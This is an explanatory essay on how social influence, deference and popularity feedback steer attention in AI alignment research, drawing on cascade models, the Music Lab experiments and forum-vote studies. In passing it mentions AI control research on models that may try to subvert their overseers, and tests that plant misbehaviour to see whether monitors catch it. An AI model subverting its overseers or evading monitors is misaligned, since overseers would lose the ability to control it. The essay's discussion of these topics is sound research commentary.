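# How Social Influence and Popularity Shape Which Alignment Research Gets Attention

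## What does attention mean in alignment research, and when does it count as herding?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The term usually also covers related technical AI safety work, such as tests for dangerous behaviour and monitors that catch it. There is far more of it than anyone can read. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has about 800 links to work from roughly one year. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and still call the result shallow.

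Researchers choose what to read, and partly what to work on, by looking at what others have upvoted, cited and recommended. This saves time, but it may also crowd people onto fashionable topics for reasons that have little to do with merit. It is hard to tell whether this happens, partly because "attention" and "herding" can each mean several things.

### Agendas and where the work appears

People in the field sort their work into research agendas, lines of work that share a problem and methods. Four examples:

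- Interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.
- Alignment training is the development of methods and data for training a model to behave well. In Anthropic's *Alignment*, the AI company's page about its own efforts, the aim is a model that is helpful, harmless and honest.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to keep AI systems aligned when people cannot practically check the outputs themselves. The examples in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) include debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.
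- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, optimisation and decision-making, with the eventual goal of stating what it would mean for a very capable AI to be aligned.

Research agendas are loosely defined. Arb Research groups alignment work into about 70 agendas and admits that the work in one may share methods, aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". So an agenda is sometimes a problem and sometimes a group of people who follow each other's work, and a headcount by agenda doesn't distinguish the two.

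Alignment research appears at machine learning conferences, on the preprint server arXiv, on the blogs of AI companies, and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These outlets give different pictures of the field. Someone who read only conference proceedings would conclude that almost nobody works on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper that three large conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, and only nine of those papers concern control. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control for a single year.

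### The forms attention takes

Attention here means the views, votes, citations, recruits and money that a piece of work receives from other people. A view takes the least effort, since the reader spends only a few minutes. A vote takes one more click, though only forum members can cast one. A citation comes from someone writing their own paper, often months later. Recruits take up an agenda as their job and may spend years on it. Money comes from funders and companies, and much of it goes to pay the recruits.

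One piece of work can do well on some of these kinds of attention and badly on others, because the people who give them have different purposes and commit different amounts of time or money. Vote scores for the same work can also differ between sites. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Neel Nanda and six co-authors (2025) explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more immediately practical problems. The post has a score of 151 on LessWrong and 62 on the Alignment Forum, which counts the votes of a narrower group.

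Citation counts may also miss the attention that informal research notes get. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Their note appeared in *Circuits Updates*, where Anthropic's interpretability team posts early ideas, along with minor points it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". Other researchers can pick up such a result within days.

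The gap between staff and publications is even wider. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by correcting their outputs, yet it lists only 18 outputs under the two headings with that name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are interpretability tools that split a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. Arb estimates that 50 to 100 people work on them and lists 44 outputs. The likely reason for the difference is that people who tune commercial products publish less.

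Recruits and money can also go where papers are few or opinion is divided. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains new alignment researchers, runs a theory track that includes agent foundations because it thinks experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. The news outlet The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works. One rich buyer can help an agenda more than many upvotes can, even if the buyer doesn't share the voters' opinion.

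So a claim that attention is crowding onto some topic is incomplete until it specifies the kind of attention, such as votes or careers. Crowding would be a minor problem if votes were concentrated but careers were well spread, and a serious one if careers were concentrated, even with well-spread votes.

### From one copied choice to a fad

Social influence is a change in someone's choice caused by seeing what others chose. For example, a reader is socially influenced if they open a post because its score is 151 but would have skipped it at 5.

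Popularity feedback is a loop in which attention makes work more visible and visibility brings more attention. This loop can occur without social influence. Suppose a site puts high-scoring posts at the top of the page but hides the scores. Hiding the scores would stop readers from copying one another, but readers who start at the top would still add to the lead of the posts that were already ahead.

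Cumulative advantage is the tendency of early success to bring further success, regardless of the quality of the work. Popularity feedback can cause it. Funding can too, as when an early grant pays for assistants who produce more papers, and those papers lead to the next grant.

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the economic theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) warn that even specialists use "herding" in several senses. They say a herd exists once everyone behaves alike from some point on. That definition would include researchers who had seen all of one another's evidence and correctly agreed. A narrower sense is more useful for judging a research field: herding is convergence that comes from watching what others do rather than from having the same evidence.

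The best-known account of how sensible people end up herding is the information cascade, in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Alignment researchers know the idea well, though they may still herd. The LessWrong wiki entry *Information Cascades* defines the term much as economists do: each person may be rational to update on other people's beliefs, but the community can still end up with a self-reinforcing opinion that does not match reality.

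A fad is a rapid rise and fall in interest that new evidence about a topic's value does not explain. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention surgical procedures that came and went because physicians relied on what other physicians were doing. The term is hard to apply because evidence can also make interest fall quickly, as when researchers abandon a method after it fails their tests.

### Measuring how unequal attention is

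The usual summary of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every item gets the same share, to nearly 1, when one item gets everything. Take five papers with 100 citations between them. Write down the difference in citations for each of the ten possible pairs, and add the differences up. Then

Gini = (sum of the pair differences) / (number of papers × total citations).

Here the bottom line is 5 × 100 = 500.

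| Citations of the five papers | Sum of pair differences | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 2, 3, 5, 10, 80 | 326 | 0.65 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 400 | 0.80 |

The coefficient cannot exceed 0.80 with five papers but can reach 0.999 with a thousand, so comparisons between very small and large groups need care.

The more important limitation is that the formula doesn't account for quality. In the row that gives 0.65, the result would be the same whether the paper with 80 citations was the best of the five or the worst. Zero isn't the natural target either, because if one paper solves a problem and the other four do not, equal citations would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

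### Four reasons for a crowd

Suppose that a large share of alignment researchers work on one agenda. There are at least four possible reasons:

1. They copy each other.
2. They hold the same evidence.
3. The work is easier to do and to show.
4. Someone pays for it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on copying in transplant queues, where patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. Similarly, a student might skip a research agenda because no respected researcher seems to work on it, when each of those researchers skipped it for the same reason.

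Shared evidence can draw just as many researchers to one approach without any of them copying the others. It can also mislead them, which may have happened in interpretability. Early studies of image models found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Anyone who accepted this had a good reason to stop studying neurons directly and train a second model, such as an SAE, to separate the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that much of the field, Cammarata included, misread this evidence. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in an image model's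 last layer are easy to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, many people made the same mistake at once, but that alone would not make it herding. Whether it was herding depends on how many of them accepted the conclusion because everyone else seemed to hold it, and how many examined the neurons and got it wrong themselves. The essay's argument is about neural networks and doesn't settle this.

Researchers may also choose a topic because it is easier to work on, which is different from following evidence or copying others. Some problems are legible, meaning that outsiders can easily see why they matter and whether anyone is making progress. A junior researcher who needs a paper soon will sensibly prefer a legible problem. Arb Research concedes that its own review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", despite trying to include other work. Popularity can also make a topic easier,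 since a popular method comes with shared code, colleagues to ask and reviewers who understand it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that behaviour can converge this way, through payoffs, without anyone learning from others. Newcomers join because the method has become easier to use, and their opinion of its merit may not have changed.

Funding also affects what researchers work on. Arb Research's review lists sparse autoencoders as funded by "everyone, roughly". Researchers go where the salaries are, and a funder with a considered view of what matters can staff an agenda quickly. But funders read the same forums and talk to the same people as everyone else. If they fund what is already popular, researchers who follow the money are indirectly following the crowd.

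### Why a crowded topic proves little

These reasons produce much the same pattern of attention. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, people choose one after another between two options, and each has a private, imperfect clue about which is better. They eventually all choose the better option if they can see one another's clues, but if they can see only one another's choices, they often all end up choosing the worse one. An observer who looks only at the choices made at the end sees unanimity in both cases.

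Recent changes of direction in interpretability pose the same puzzle. A year after DeepMind's team explained its move away from reverse-engineering, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's team was shifting from seeking a full understanding of networks towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives reasons specific to 2026: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and real incidents of misbehaviour now need investigating. Anthropic's team may therefore not have been simply following DeepMind's, despite the resemblance. If a third team changes course next year, it might be copying these two prominent teams, but it could equally be responding to the same incident reports.

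The crowd may also be right. Some problems matter more than others, and a field that spread its people evenly over 70 agendas would waste most of their effort. The case against crowding is that nobody yet knows which agendas will work, and that the fiftieth person on a topic usually adds less than the fifth. Both points can be true, so a crowd's size alone doesn't show whether it is too large.

### What would show herding

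Strong evidence of herding would be the same work getting different amounts of attention after different early exposure. Imagine releasing one post into two identical copies of the alignment field, where by chance it gets twenty upvotes in its first hour in one copy and none in the other. If a year later it has a stream of follow-up papers in the first copy and none in the second, the difference can't come from the post's merit, the evidence in it, the ease of the work or the funding available at the start, because those were the same in both.

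An experimenter can give a random selection of posts an early boost to approximate comparing two copies of the field. On average the boosted posts are as good as the rest, so any lasting difference in attention comes from the boost. Field experiments have already been used to study social influence in hiring. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite some which found that employers hold a spell of unemployment against applicants, apparently because they take it as a sign that other employers rejected them.

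An early push usually raises both a post's score and its position on the page, so a proper test for herding has to vary the two separately to distinguish social influence from visibility. The test also has to track the forms of attention that take more time or money, because twenty extra votes that lead to a new hire would matter much more than twenty that lead only to thirty more votes.

Herding is harder to test for in research agendas than in individual posts. Interpretability has had only one history, and no experimenter can rerun it with a worse start. Anyone who suspects herding in an agenda therefore has to reason from single posts and papers, where early luck does vary, and then ask whether the effect of that luck lasts as researchers, reviewers and funders repeatedly re-evaluate the work.

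## Why would careful researchers follow the crowd?

Copying other people is often sensible. If two good researchers take up an agenda, they probably had reasons, so a third who knows little about it can learn something from their choice. But such copying can build into a mistaken information cascade, even if nobody in it is lazy or wants to fit in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed this independently. One of Banerjee's opening examples is an academic who picks a topic because it is "hot".

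### How a cascade starts

Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether to join a new agenda. The agenda has an even chance of being worth joining. Each researcher has read a little and formed a private impression, which is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers decided, but not their private impressions. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

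Ana decides first. She has only her own impression, so she joins if it is favourable and stays away if it isn't. Her choice therefore reveals her impression exactly.

Ben sees that Ana joined. If his impression is favourable too, he joins. If it is unfavourable, it cancels hers, and he tosses the coin.

Cleo sees that both of them joined. She knows that Ana's impression was favourable and that Ben's probably was, although he may have tossed a coin. Together these outweigh her own impression even if it is unfavourable, so she joins either way. The cascade begins here. The next person learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position she was and joins too, as does everyone after him.

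If Ana and Ben had made different choices, Cleo would know that their impressions conflicted. She would ignore both and decide as if she were first.

Now suppose the agenda really is worth joining. Ana and Ben both stay away if both have the wrong impression (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or if Ana has the wrong one, Ben has the right one and his coin goes against it (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). That makes 0.195. They both join with probability 0.595. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they split and the process restarts with the same odds. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. For impressions that are right with probability p, the general formula is

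P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying does help, but only slightly. Pooling the impressions would help far more:

| Accuracy of each impression | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 101 independent impressions is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
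| 70% | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

The group has plenty of information in total, but its members never reveal most of it. In an extreme example from Banerjee, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, A and B. The initial odds that A is better are 51 to 49. Ninety-nine diners have private signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she goes by the initial odds and picks A, and everyone behind her does the same. Her choice is reasonable for her, but it hides her signal from the other 98.

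### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the impressions of very few people, however many have joined since. People who join later know this if they understand their situation. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private impression can be enough to make the next person use their own judgement again. They mention oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A new study contradicted those reports and ended the fad, but a later one found that oat bran was moderately effective.

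Even a suspicion that things have changed can break a cascade. In one of their examples, the true answer has a 5% chance of reversing after the hundredth person. People who aren't sure whether it has reversed go back to their own impressions, and the crowd changes sides more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the true answer does. So if alignment researchers suddenly abandon an agenda, they may have learned very little that counts against it.

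Researchers who use a method for its shared code and jobs won't abandon it over one disappointing paper, but those who copied others might. A crowd's quick breakup is therefore evidence that its members were copying each other, but only weak evidence, because a strong negative result would also drive away researchers who had never copied anyone.

### What people can see of each other

Votes can start a cascade as easily as a list of named choices can. In the 1992 model, the next person learns as much from the number who joined minus the number who refused as from the full history. A forum score resembles that number, and readers can easily mistake a hundred upvotes for a hundred judgements. If everyone after the first few voters simply followed the score, those upvotes contain only as much information as two or three judgements.

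A group that sees its members' evidence, and not just their votes, eventually gets the answer right. Research papers print their evidence, but researchers usually have to decide what to read before they have seen it, and nobody can check everything afterwards. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory, and they expect a theory's acceptance to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters. In another of their examples, a referee who learns that two journals have already rejected a paper counts the rejections against it, despite being able to read the paper.

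Joining an agenda or staying away also hides how confident a researcher is, since someone who is 55% confident makes the same choice as someone who is 95% confident. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally disappear if each person's action can vary slightly with their private evidence, because later people can then work out what that evidence was. A researcher who publicly puts an agenda's chance of success at 35% is more useful to the next person than one who upvotes it.

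### What happens in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the best-known early test of information cascades. Participants each privately saw one ball from a hidden urn, then took turns guessing which of two urns it was, knowing the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early guesses agreed. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added variants, including one that rewarded people for agreeing with others, and also found substantial cascades.

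People copy others less readily than the theory predicts, though. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and looked at situations where participants would have done better to go against their own signal. Most of the time, they followed it anyway. On average, they abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

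In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) concluded that participants were stubborn, but less so than the original analysis had suggested. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experiments had fixed and known accuracies. Using the true values and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that participants who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in the original analysis. Participants who should have trusted their own signal did so 92% of the time.

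Stubborn people lose a little money in these games, but they help everyone who chooses after them, because their choices still carry information. Real groups may therefore suffer less from cascades than you would expect from the table above.

This offers little reassurance about alignment research. Laboratory participants are given a signal and told how accurate it is. An alignment researcher may need weeks to form an independent view of an agenda and still not know how far to trust it. Both differences probably make copying more tempting. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect that when information takes time or money to gather, people will gather it only until a cascade starts. Experience doesn't seem to prevent copying either, since the later survey cites an experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade went against their own signals and followed other people's mistakes.

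### Deferring to a leader

The group can do worse if Ana is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose she is right 72% of the time and everyone else 70%. When she and Ben disagree, he now follows her instead of tossing a coin, and everyone else follows her too. The whole group then relies on one impression and is wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% when everyone was equally well informed. With these numbers, the group gains from having a leader only if she is right more than about 75% of the time. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped the junior judges from simply agreeing with their elders.

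People in alignment have worried about this for years. In 2019, several LessWrong members posted a series of questions about information cascades and offered a small cash prize for useful work. The general question drew 42 comments, while the questions about how large the harm is and which fields suffer from it drew two each.

Much of the later argument concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early essays on the dangers of AI brought many people into the field. In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT (2025) describes following him. When people asked TsviBT in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would give a long argument about the design of possible agents. He now wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that the subject seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. He thinks the people around Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical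 research and too little into persuading the world not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference".

This is one person's recollection, and we can't know whether the same people would have chosen differently in the 2010s without Yudkowsky. Even so, it exposes a weakness in the idea that published reasons protect a field from cascades. TsviBT says his long argument was also true, but a listener would have taken it for an independent judgement when it largely repeated Yudkowsky's.

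The researcher Wei Dai disagreed in the comments, mainly with the excuse for deferring and less with the account of the damage it did. Dai listed strategic mistakes that had seemed obvious at the time, such as Yudkowsky's belief that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first. TsviBT replied that each question would take a career by itself. Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background and that people had wrongly deferred to him on which strategy to choose. That distinction seems right and applies well beyond Yudkowsky, since someone can be the first to see that a problem matters and still be a poor guide to what should be done about it.

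The exchange also produced a small example of popularity feedback. Another commenter took the 31 points on Dai's opening comment as a sign that readers valued it. Dai warned against reading too much into the score, because an early strong upvote had put the comment on the front page, where people may have upvoted it without the context.

Careful researchers still have good reason to defer to others. In the cascade model, copying is the better choice for each follower. If each person's own impression is right 70% of the time, someone who copies is right about 75% of the time. Laboratory participants who refused to copy mostly earned less as a result. Researchers also can't investigate every question that bears on their work, and one who insisted on doing so would have no time for the work itself.

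TsviBT accepts all this, and mainly wants people to admit when they are deferring. His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), recommends naming the person an opinion came from, so that listeners who hear it from three people don't count it three times. It also recommends that people who adjust a probability towards the consensus also give the unadjusted figure. These disclosures take only a sentence or so, though they can be a little embarrassing. In terms of the cascade model, they let others see the private signal that deferring would otherwise hide.

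### When evaluators favour their own side

A field can also stay wrong without anyone copying anyone. The title of *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) comes from experiments in which two species of flour beetle shared a jar. One species always died out, though not always the less fit one. Beetles eat eggs and prefer those of the other species, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead.

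In their model, the species are two schools of scientists, Old and New, and New has the more accurate theory. Established scientists train students, who keep their teacher's theory for life. An established scientist chosen at random then decides whether each student gets a permanent post, based partly on the quality of the student's research and partly on whether the student shares the scientist's theory.

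Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of New students and 50% of Old students would get posts on research quality alone. Each evaluator then raises the chances of students on their own side by ten percentage points and lowers those of students on the other side by ten. If only a tenth of the established scientists are New, the New students' success rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%, and the Old students' is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60% = 58%, so the worse theory gains ground. The better theory would need more than a quarter of the established posts to grow.

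Now suppose better instruments show up the flaws in Old research, so that only 30% of Old students would succeed on quality alone. With New still at a tenth, the rates become 52% and 38%, and New takes over. In general, the truth wins from any starting share if the gap in success rates on quality alone is more than twice the bias. Otherwise it needs a starting share above

1/2 − gap / (4 × bias).

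Weak evidence and biased evaluators are dangerous together. Akerlof and Michaillat give the historical example of Galileo's telescope. Astronomers had been able to adjust an Earth-centred system whenever an observation didn't fit, but the telescope made those adjustments much harder to believe.

This trap is harder to escape than a cascade. A small amount of public evidence can end a cascade, because the people in it know how little evidence it is based on. The scientists in *Beetles* never change their minds, so new evidence helps only if it is strong enough to change who gets the jobs.

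Alignment is partly a field like this. Some of its work can be tested fairly sharply. For example, researchers can plant misbehaviour and see whether a monitor catches it, and a rival team can check the result. But many agendas ultimately aim at AI systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can yet run the decisive experiment on those systems. The evidence for these agendas is therefore weak in the way needed for the model to apply.

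The bias is harder to establish. Akerlof and Michaillat cite sociological work which found that academics favour their own school of thought in admissions, grants and tenure. Alignment's mentors and grantmakers probably do the same, but nobody seems to have measured it. The assumption that people keep one theory for life clearly fails in alignment, where whole interpretability teams have recently changed direction. The field also has no single gate like tenure, so someone whom one group turns down can post their work on a forum or find another funder.

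The model probably fits the more theoretical agendas best. Newcomers there have few results to go by and depend heavily on what established people find promising. TsviBT, who has mentored in several training programmes, describes newcomers going round workshops asking the experts what to work on. He says he tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", but never really worked out how to do it.

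## What do experiments show when people can see what others chose?

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), researchers at Columbia University, built a website called Music Lab for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On the site, 14,341 people chose among the same songs in separate copies of a small music market. The copies let the researchers rerun the market's history, which nobody can do for alignment research.

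### The Music Lab experiment

The site offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Salganik and colleagues picked the bands at random from a music-hosting site and removed any that toured widely. Neither a student-radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of the bands on the final list. The visitors were mostly American teenagers. They saw a menu of bands and song titles, clicked on a title to hear the song, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it. The median visitor played one song and downloaded nothing.

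The site put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, who saw only the names. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Because visitors were assigned at random, the worlds differed systematically only in what their earlier visitors had happened to download.

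Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with different visitors. The weak display showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, with the download counts beside them. The strong display showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) later reported, in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, that the strong display raised a visitor's chance of playing the most popular song from about 20% to almost 50%, and lowered the chance of playing a song of average popularity from 7% to about 5%.

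The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world, and inequality by the Gini coefficient of these shares. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the gap between a song's shares in two worlds over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another has a gap of 3 percentage points. Some gap would appear by chance even if nobody saw the download counts, so they also randomly split the independent group in half a thousand times and compared the halves.

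The Gini coefficients below come from Salganik and Watts. The average gaps appear in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reanalyzes the same data.

| Layout | Download counts | Gini coefficient | Average gap between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | hidden | 0.24 | 0.5 points |
| Grid, random order | shown | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.8 points |
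| Column, random order | hidden | 0.19 | 0.4 points |
| Column, most downloaded first | shown | 0.45 to 0.56 | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 points is large.

The weak display gives the cleaner evidence of copying, because a song's download count didn't affect its position. Showing the counts raised inequality in all eight worlds, though the smallest increase was only from 0.24 to 0.28. The strong display also put popular songs in the best positions, and even its most equal world was more unequal than any world in the weak display. Ranking songs by popularity therefore seems to raise inequality more than showing the counts alone. The comparison isn't exact, since the layout also changed from a grid to a column.

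### What "quality" means here

The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could copy anyone else. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the same song's success could vary widely between worlds. Salganik and Watts found that using songs' shares in the independent group to predict their shares in a strong-display world gave only 16% less error than assuming that all 48 songs would do equally well.

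In the 2009 paper, they call this measure "appeal" and warn that it isn't necessarily quality. The distinction may not matter much for pop songs. If most people who hear a song without knowing its popularity like it, the song has mostly served its purpose. But a research paper can impress every independent reader and still be wrong. So we can use Music Lab to measure how far a crowd's choices differ from what its members would have chosen alone, which is the right test for herding, but not whether they would have chosen well.

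### Popularity changes what people try

Visitors who downloaded a song first decided to play it, then decided to keep it after hearing it. Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts influenced only the decision to play. They support this with a simulation in which visitors pick a song by its title, position and download count, then download it at the rate the independent group did. The simulation closely reproduces the inequality and unpredictability of the original experiment. The results can therefore be explained without any influence on people's opinions of what they heard, though the simulation doesn't rule out some.

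If research works the same way, popularity affects which papers people open more than what they think after reading them. Bad papers that became popular would then do limited damage, since readers would notice their flaws. The greater harm would be that good papers with an unlucky start go mostly unread.

The 2009 paper also reports a replication that supports the importance of trying songs. Salganik and Watts emailed 13,546 people who had taken part in an unrelated study, and recruited 2,930 participants who were older, more often male and more international than the teenagers. They split them between one independent group and two worlds with the strong display. These participants gave the songs an average of 2.6 stars, compared with 3.3 from the teenagers, but played about twice as many songs. Inequality in their two worlds was about as high as among the teenagers.

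Outcomes were again less predictable when people could see the counts, but the effect was smaller than among the teenagers. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because participants played seven songs each instead of three or four, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. This is plausible, but with only two worlds, the estimate comes from a single comparison.

Success with one audience also did almost nothing to predict success with the other. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Using a world from one audience to predict a world from the other reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons purely suggestive, but the results are a reason not to treat a post's popularity on one forum as evidence that a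 different group of researchers would have liked it too.

### When the ranking is false

Salganik and Watts had also deceived visitors in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. They let a song ranking form in two worlds, then reversed it. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later visitors saw the false counts plus any downloads since the swap.

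For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but overall popularity matched appeal less well than it would have without the false counts, and people downloaded fewer songs in total. The account by Krumme and colleagues offers a likely reason for the fall in downloads. If counts decide what people play, false counts send them to songs they don't want to keep.

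Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. The inversion had promoted the less appealing song in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the more appealing one was gaining ground when the experiment stopped. The inversion had moved the best song to the bottom of a page that visitors had to scroll down. Among the second half of the visitors, it still beat the worst song by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other.

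Van de Rijt's argument depends on how strongly people copy. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happen to take A. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of the next group choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share. The people after them see a weaker signal, fewer of them choose A, and eventually B takes the lead. A can stay ahead permanently only if, at some point, the share of new people choosing it is at least as large as the share who chose it before.

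Across several experiments, van de Rijt found that people copied less than that. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after hearing several actors give an obviously wrong answer. Participants gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone before them had done so, and 9% of the time when one person had answered correctly. Other people's opinions seem to have more influence when the options are about equally good. In a wine tasting with fake earlier ratings, people tended to prefer the higher-rated of two identical wines, but only 17% preferred a wine containing vinegar to an ordinary wine with a lower fake rating.

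Van de Rijt then ran a larger experiment to see whether the more appealing of two options would eventually overtake one that started far ahead. In it, 5,068 people faced seven choices between pairs of options such as pictures, pieces of music, election candidates and environmental proposals. For most participants, the less appealing option started with about 93% of the choices in a fake tally. The more appealing option overtook it in all seven cases.

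This took a lot of people. The fake lead was around a hundred votes, and about 3,500 participants saw the tallies. If 60% of people choose the better option and nobody copies, each person closes the gap by 0.2 votes on average, so erasing a lead of a hundred takes 500 people. Many papers on specialist topics will never have that many careful readers.

The correction also failed when popularity limited what people could choose. In another version, each participant saw only the options that two earlier participants had picked, and had no choice if both had picked the same one. The less appealing option stayed ahead in two of the seven cases, the election and the environmental proposals. Van de Rijt concludes that bad options usually get stuck at the top more because people rarely encounter the alternatives than because they want to follow the crowd. One of Van de Rijt's examples is science,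 where lectures, textbooks and long citation records make famous scholars' work much easier to find.

The original Music Lab data fit this fairly well. Van de Rijt compared each world's song ranking with the independent group's, where a correlation of 1 would mean identical order. In the weak display, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second, about the level expected without influence. Correction was slower in the strong display, which gave popular songs the best positions. The average correlation there rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with the 0.75 expected without influence, and it fell in one of the eight worlds.

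Van de Rijt claims only that the order of popularity usually comes right in the end, and the sizes of the shares may still be wrong. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the strong display to 100,000 plays, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.52 to 0.69, while the average gap between worlds fell from 1.2 points to 0.8. The best song could rank first in two worlds and still have a very different share in each. That difference would matter in a research field, where funders have to decide whether the leading agenda gets thirty people or three hundred.

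### What one random vote does

People in Music Lab downloaded songs for their own use, but forum voters are also telling other people what they think. Someone who sees a score and believes it is wrong can vote to change it, so seeing the score may lead a voter to go against the crowd.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each new comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had been given an upvote than if it had been given no vote. By the end, the comments given an upvote had scores 25% higher on average than those given no vote.

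The site didn't sort comments by score, so the extra vote couldn't move a comment to a better position. A LessWrong member who discussed the experiment in *Meta* inferred that the bias would be worse on forums that do sort by score, such as LessWrong. This inference fits the Music Lab results and Wei Dai's suspicion that an early strong upvote had inflated the score of the comment about deference.

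Unlike comments with a random upvote, comments with a random downvote ended up with about the same score as untouched comments. They attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people herded on the negative rating while others corrected it, and the two effects cancelled out. Comments with a random upvote received no more downvotes than usual, so people did not correct their inflated scores in the same way.

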